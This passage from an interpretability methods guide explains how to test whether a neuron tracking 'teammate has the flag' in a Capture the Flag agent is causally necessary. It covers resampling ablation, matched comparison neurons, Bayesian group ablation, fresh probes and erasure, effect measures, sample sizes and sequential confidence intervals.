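At every step when the teammate has the flag, the experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a similar moment when the teammate didn't have it. For their analysis of behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 56 yes-or-no features at each step, including distances to the bases, the type of room and which players were visible. The two moments should match on as many of these as possible. The flag's location can't match, so the experimenter should try moments when the flag is at its base and moments when it is stray.

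*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, calls resampling probably the most principled kind of ablation. The replacement value occurs naturally, and choosing the source situations can control for other differences. A useful check is to replace the activation with its value from another moment when the teammate did have the flag. If this changes the agent's choices just as much, the effect depends little on the flag.

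The agent's recurrent cores are LSTMs, which carry a second set of values, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. Overwriting only the neuron's activation leaves its cell state intact, so the neuron can recover at the next step. The experimenter should therefore run one version that overwrites only the activation and another that also overwrites the cell state.

The details of how an ablation is implemented can decide the result. Huang found existing code that was meant to remove one attention head but instead removed a mixture of all the heads in its layer. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

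The experimenter should also repeat the test with another replacement value. Li and Subramani, for example, reran their main experiments with mean ablation. They also mention optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm. If even that constant changes the agent's choices, the agent depends on the neuron's variation, and a poor choice of replacement value doesn't explain the result.

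### Neurons for comparison

Three kinds of comparison neuron are useful: equally active but unselective neurons, random neurons, and the next most selective ones for the same state. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physical equations, gives a simple way to find the equally active ones. Adapted to neurons, it ranks candidates by

mismatch = |a − a*| + |L − L*|

Here a is a candidate's mean activation and L is the overall size of its outgoing weights. The starred values, a* and L*, are the same quantities for the neuron under test. *PhysSAE* uses the ten candidates with the smallest mismatch.

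Even if the neurons' averages match, overwriting could change the selective neuron's activation much more than an unselective neuron's. The selective neuron might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, while the unselective one moves only from 0.5 to 0.45. The selective neuron could then have a larger effect just because its activation changed more. For a fair comparison, the unselective neuron's replacement values should come from moments when its activation differs by about 0.8 from the value being overwritten.

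To see how unusual the teammate neuron's effect is, the experimenter can compare it with the effects of overwriting other neurons. If the core had 256 neurons, the experimenter could overwrite each of the other 255 in turn. If none had as large an effect, the probability that a neuron picked at random would have the largest effect is 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

### Removing groups of neurons

If overwriting one neuron has no effect, the next step is to overwrite the two, four, eight and sixteen most selective neurons, and to compare each group with equally large groups of unselective ones. The experimenter has to overwrite the whole group in the same run, because adding up the effects of single neurons would miss redundancy.

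The most selective neurons may not be the right group to test, and trying every possible group quickly becomes impractical. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ask which units a network probably kept, given that it performed well, rather than how well it performs without certain units. They first treat every set of kept units as equally likely, then weight each set by p/(1 − p), where p is the network's performance with only that set.

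Suppose two neurons are redundant, so an agent succeeds 95% of the time with either or both but 50% of the time with neither. If we weight each combination by its odds of success, the weights are 19 for both neurons, 19 for the first alone, 19 for the second alone and 1 for neither. A combination drawn in proportion to these weights includes the first neuron with probability 38/58, or 66%. If the agent needed the first neuron and never used the second, the weights would be 19, 19, 1 and 1, and the probability would be 38/40, or 95%.

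Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as 1 − H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of whether a successful network kept the unit. Importance is 0.07 for one of the two redundant neurons and 0.71 for the needed neuron. The joint probabilities show the redundancy, because a successful network would lack both redundant neurons only 1.7% of the time, compared with 12% if their absences were independent.

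These scores depend on the weighting. Weighting each set by p alone, which is closer to ordinary Bayesian inference, would give the needed neuron an importance of only 0.07. A unit that harms performance also gets a high score, because successful networks usually lack it. The scores are therefore best for finding groups to test directly.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that predicts the features of animals. Knowing whether a successful network had kept one particular unit reduced uncertainty about its task by about 4%, while knowing the whole set of units it had kept reduced it by 83%. The layer had only 24 units, but trying all 16.8 million sets on 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours of GPU time. A second network that learned to propose likely sets gave a close approximation using about 1% of the computation. For the Capture the Flag agent, the experimenter could apply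 the method to about 20 candidate neurons and score each set on saved moments instead of whole games.

### Checking whether the information survives

After each removal, the experimenter trains a new probe on the agent's activations. If the probe can still decode who has the flag, that information may still be available to the agent. Jiang found that training new probes restored accuracy even after every direction the original probe had used was removed.

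*Shannon observables* (2025) describes a related measure called vulnerability, the information missing from the remaining neurons when one is removed. In digit-recognition networks, a neuron's vulnerability predicted how much accuracy fell when it was removed. The teammate neuron could be highly selective and still have a vulnerability near zero.

If fresh probes keep succeeding, the experimenter can erase the information from the whole hidden state. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this method to test whether a language model uses a fact, by checking whether erasing the fact changes the model's behaviour. The erasure works by repeatedly removing probe directions, a procedure Jiang later used. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that this procedure also makes random changes to the activations.

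They found two alternatives more precise. For a yes-or-no fact, mean projection removes the direction between the average activations for "yes" and "no". LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from detecting the fact. Either method could erase "my teammate has the flag", although the network might still encode it non-linearly.

### Hiding the flag display

The on-screen flag status could make up for the loss of the neuron, so the experimenter should repeat the test with this display hidden. This gives four conditions, with the display shown or hidden and the neuron intact or overwritten. If overwriting changed 2% of the agent's actions with the display and 30% without it, the agent was probably relying on the display instead.

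Hiding the display can itself disrupt the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) made four changes to the score shown to an agent playing the Atari game Amidar, such as fixing it at one value or replacing it with random numbers. These harmed the agent's play to different degrees. An experimenter should therefore try several versions of the display, such as a blank one and one that always shows the flag at its base, and measure how well the intact agent plays with each.

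Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions of this kind would work poorly on recurrent agents, because these agents can remember what they saw earlier. Keeping the same version of the display for a whole game would reduce this problem.

For this test to work, the neuron must still track the flag when the display is hidden. If it becomes inactive, overwriting it changes nothing, and the test provides little evidence about whether the agent needs it. A stricter test would also hide the reward signal that follows when a teammate picks up the flag.

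### Measuring the effect

The most sensitive measure is the change in the agent's action probabilities at a single step. The experimenter restores a saved moment, runs the agent with and without the neuron, and compares the probabilities P and Q of its 540 possible actions:

change = ½ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₅₄₀ − Q₅₄₀|)

The total variation distance between the agent's policies with and without the neuron runs from 0 to 1 and is the smallest share of actions that must differ between them. The runs with and without the neuron should use the same random numbers.

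The experimenter must calculate the change separately for steps when the teammate has the flag. If the teammate has the flag in 10% of steps, and the ablation alters 30% of actions in those steps and none in the others, only 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of all actions change, or 135 in a game of 4,500 steps. Ablating a neuron unrelated to the flag could also change 135 actions if it altered 3% of actions throughout the game, but only about 14 of those changes would occur while the teammate had the flag.

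A still more specific test compares different choices within the same situation. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, studied a network that solves Sudoku. When the network was about to put a digit in a cell, they edited its activations to indicate that the digit was already in that cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit at the third or fourth layer, the new choice was a valid move on the actual board about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that the edit ruled out one move without generally disrupting the network. Similarly, overwriting the teammate neuron should affect where the agent goes more than whether it tags an opponent directly in front of it.

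Huang found that the five chosen heads were far more important than random heads for completing word sequences, but found no reliable evidence that they mattered more for that task than for arithmetic. A first test was inconclusive (p = 0.078), and a larger one gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274).

The experimenter should also count behaviours that might depend on the neuron, such as waiting in the opponents' base while the teammate carries the flag home. Ideally, the experimenter would choose these before seeing the results, because among 32 types of behaviour a few will probably change by chance. Each comparison should start from the same saved moment, because in whole games a weakened team would capture fewer flags, so the agent would face different situations as well as respond differently to them.

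Win rate is the least sensitive measure. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of games needed with the intact agent, and again with the altered one, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 games in each arm. The total of 3,120 games is less than 1% of the number used to train the agent. Detecting a fall from 50% to 49% would take about 39,000 games in each arm.

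### Guarding against false certainty

Experimenters often check their results as they go and stop when the evidence looks strong. Each check is another chance to get a misleading result, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method that accounts for repeated checks.

The experimenter first specifies the average that the claim is about. It could be the average change in action probabilities while the teammate has the flag, taken over new games against equal opponents and over matched replacement values. Each measurement must lie between 0 and 1, as this change does, and the measurements must be independent. Neighbouring steps of a game are not independent, so each game should contribute one measurement.

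Asiaee then uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true average, however often the experimenter checks the results. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible checks. After 1,000 games, its interval is the estimate ± 0.095, compared with ± 0.043 for a similar interval that allows only one check.

A more efficient version imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the average. Starting with one unit of money, the gambler has this much after n measurements x₁, …, xₙ:

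K(m) = [1 + λ₁(x₁ − m)] × … × [1 + λₙ(xₙ − m)]

Each stake λ may depend only on earlier measurements. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. In Asiaee's tests, the method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simplest version. For example, showing that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90% of a behaviour took 102 runs instead of 1,875.

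The experimenter can also sample revealing moments more often and correct for this by weighting. If one kind of moment makes up 10% of the target situations but 40% of the sample, each example of it counts a quarter as much. When testing several neurons, the experimenter must divide the 5% risk among them, so with four neurons each gets 1.25%.

Claiming that the agent doesn't need the neuron requires an upper limit on the effect. The experimenter could decide in advance that a change of less than 1% is negligible, then continue testing until the whole interval is below 1%. Asiaee notes that these guarantees apply only to the chosen average and don't establish that it was the right one to measure.

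### Interpreting the results

In this table, "no change" means that the upper limit is below the chosen threshold.

| Overwriting the neuron | Overwriting larger groups | Fresh probe after the largest removal | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes choices while the teammate has the flag, more than comparison neurons do | Same or larger change | Either result | The neuron is necessary |
| No change | Changes choices, more than comparison groups do | Fails | Redundancy |
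| No change | No change | Fails | The agent does not use the information in these situations |
| No change | No change | Succeeds | Ambiguous: the information may be unused, or copies may remain |
| Changes choices about as much as comparison neurons do | Same as comparison groups | Either result | Ambiguous: the cause may be general disruption |

Inserting the neuron's "flag held" value when the teammate doesn't have the flag can help interpret the fourth pattern. If the agent's choices change, some later part of the network responds to the neuron, so redundancy is more likely. As Khemais showed, though, such a change would not mean the neuron is necessary.

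If the agent's choices change but its win rate doesn't, the neuron is necessary for those choices but perhaps not for winning. With 1,560 games in each arm, though, the test would detect a fall in win rate from 50% to 48% only about one time in five.

Even the first pattern could be misleading, because overwriting a neuron might affect the agent through a pathway that is inactive in normal play. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had worked through them. The distance between an altered activation and the nearest natural one did not identify these interventions. On one task, the area under the ROC curve was 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance.

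Their alternative is to hold later units within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same output, then measure how much of the effect disappears. This identified the planted pathways well when those pathways pushed individual units outside their ranges, with areas of 0.82 to 1.00. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the areas fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. An experimenter could apply the same check to the layers between the teammate neuron and the agent's actions, but it could miss a pathway that works only through unnatural combinations.
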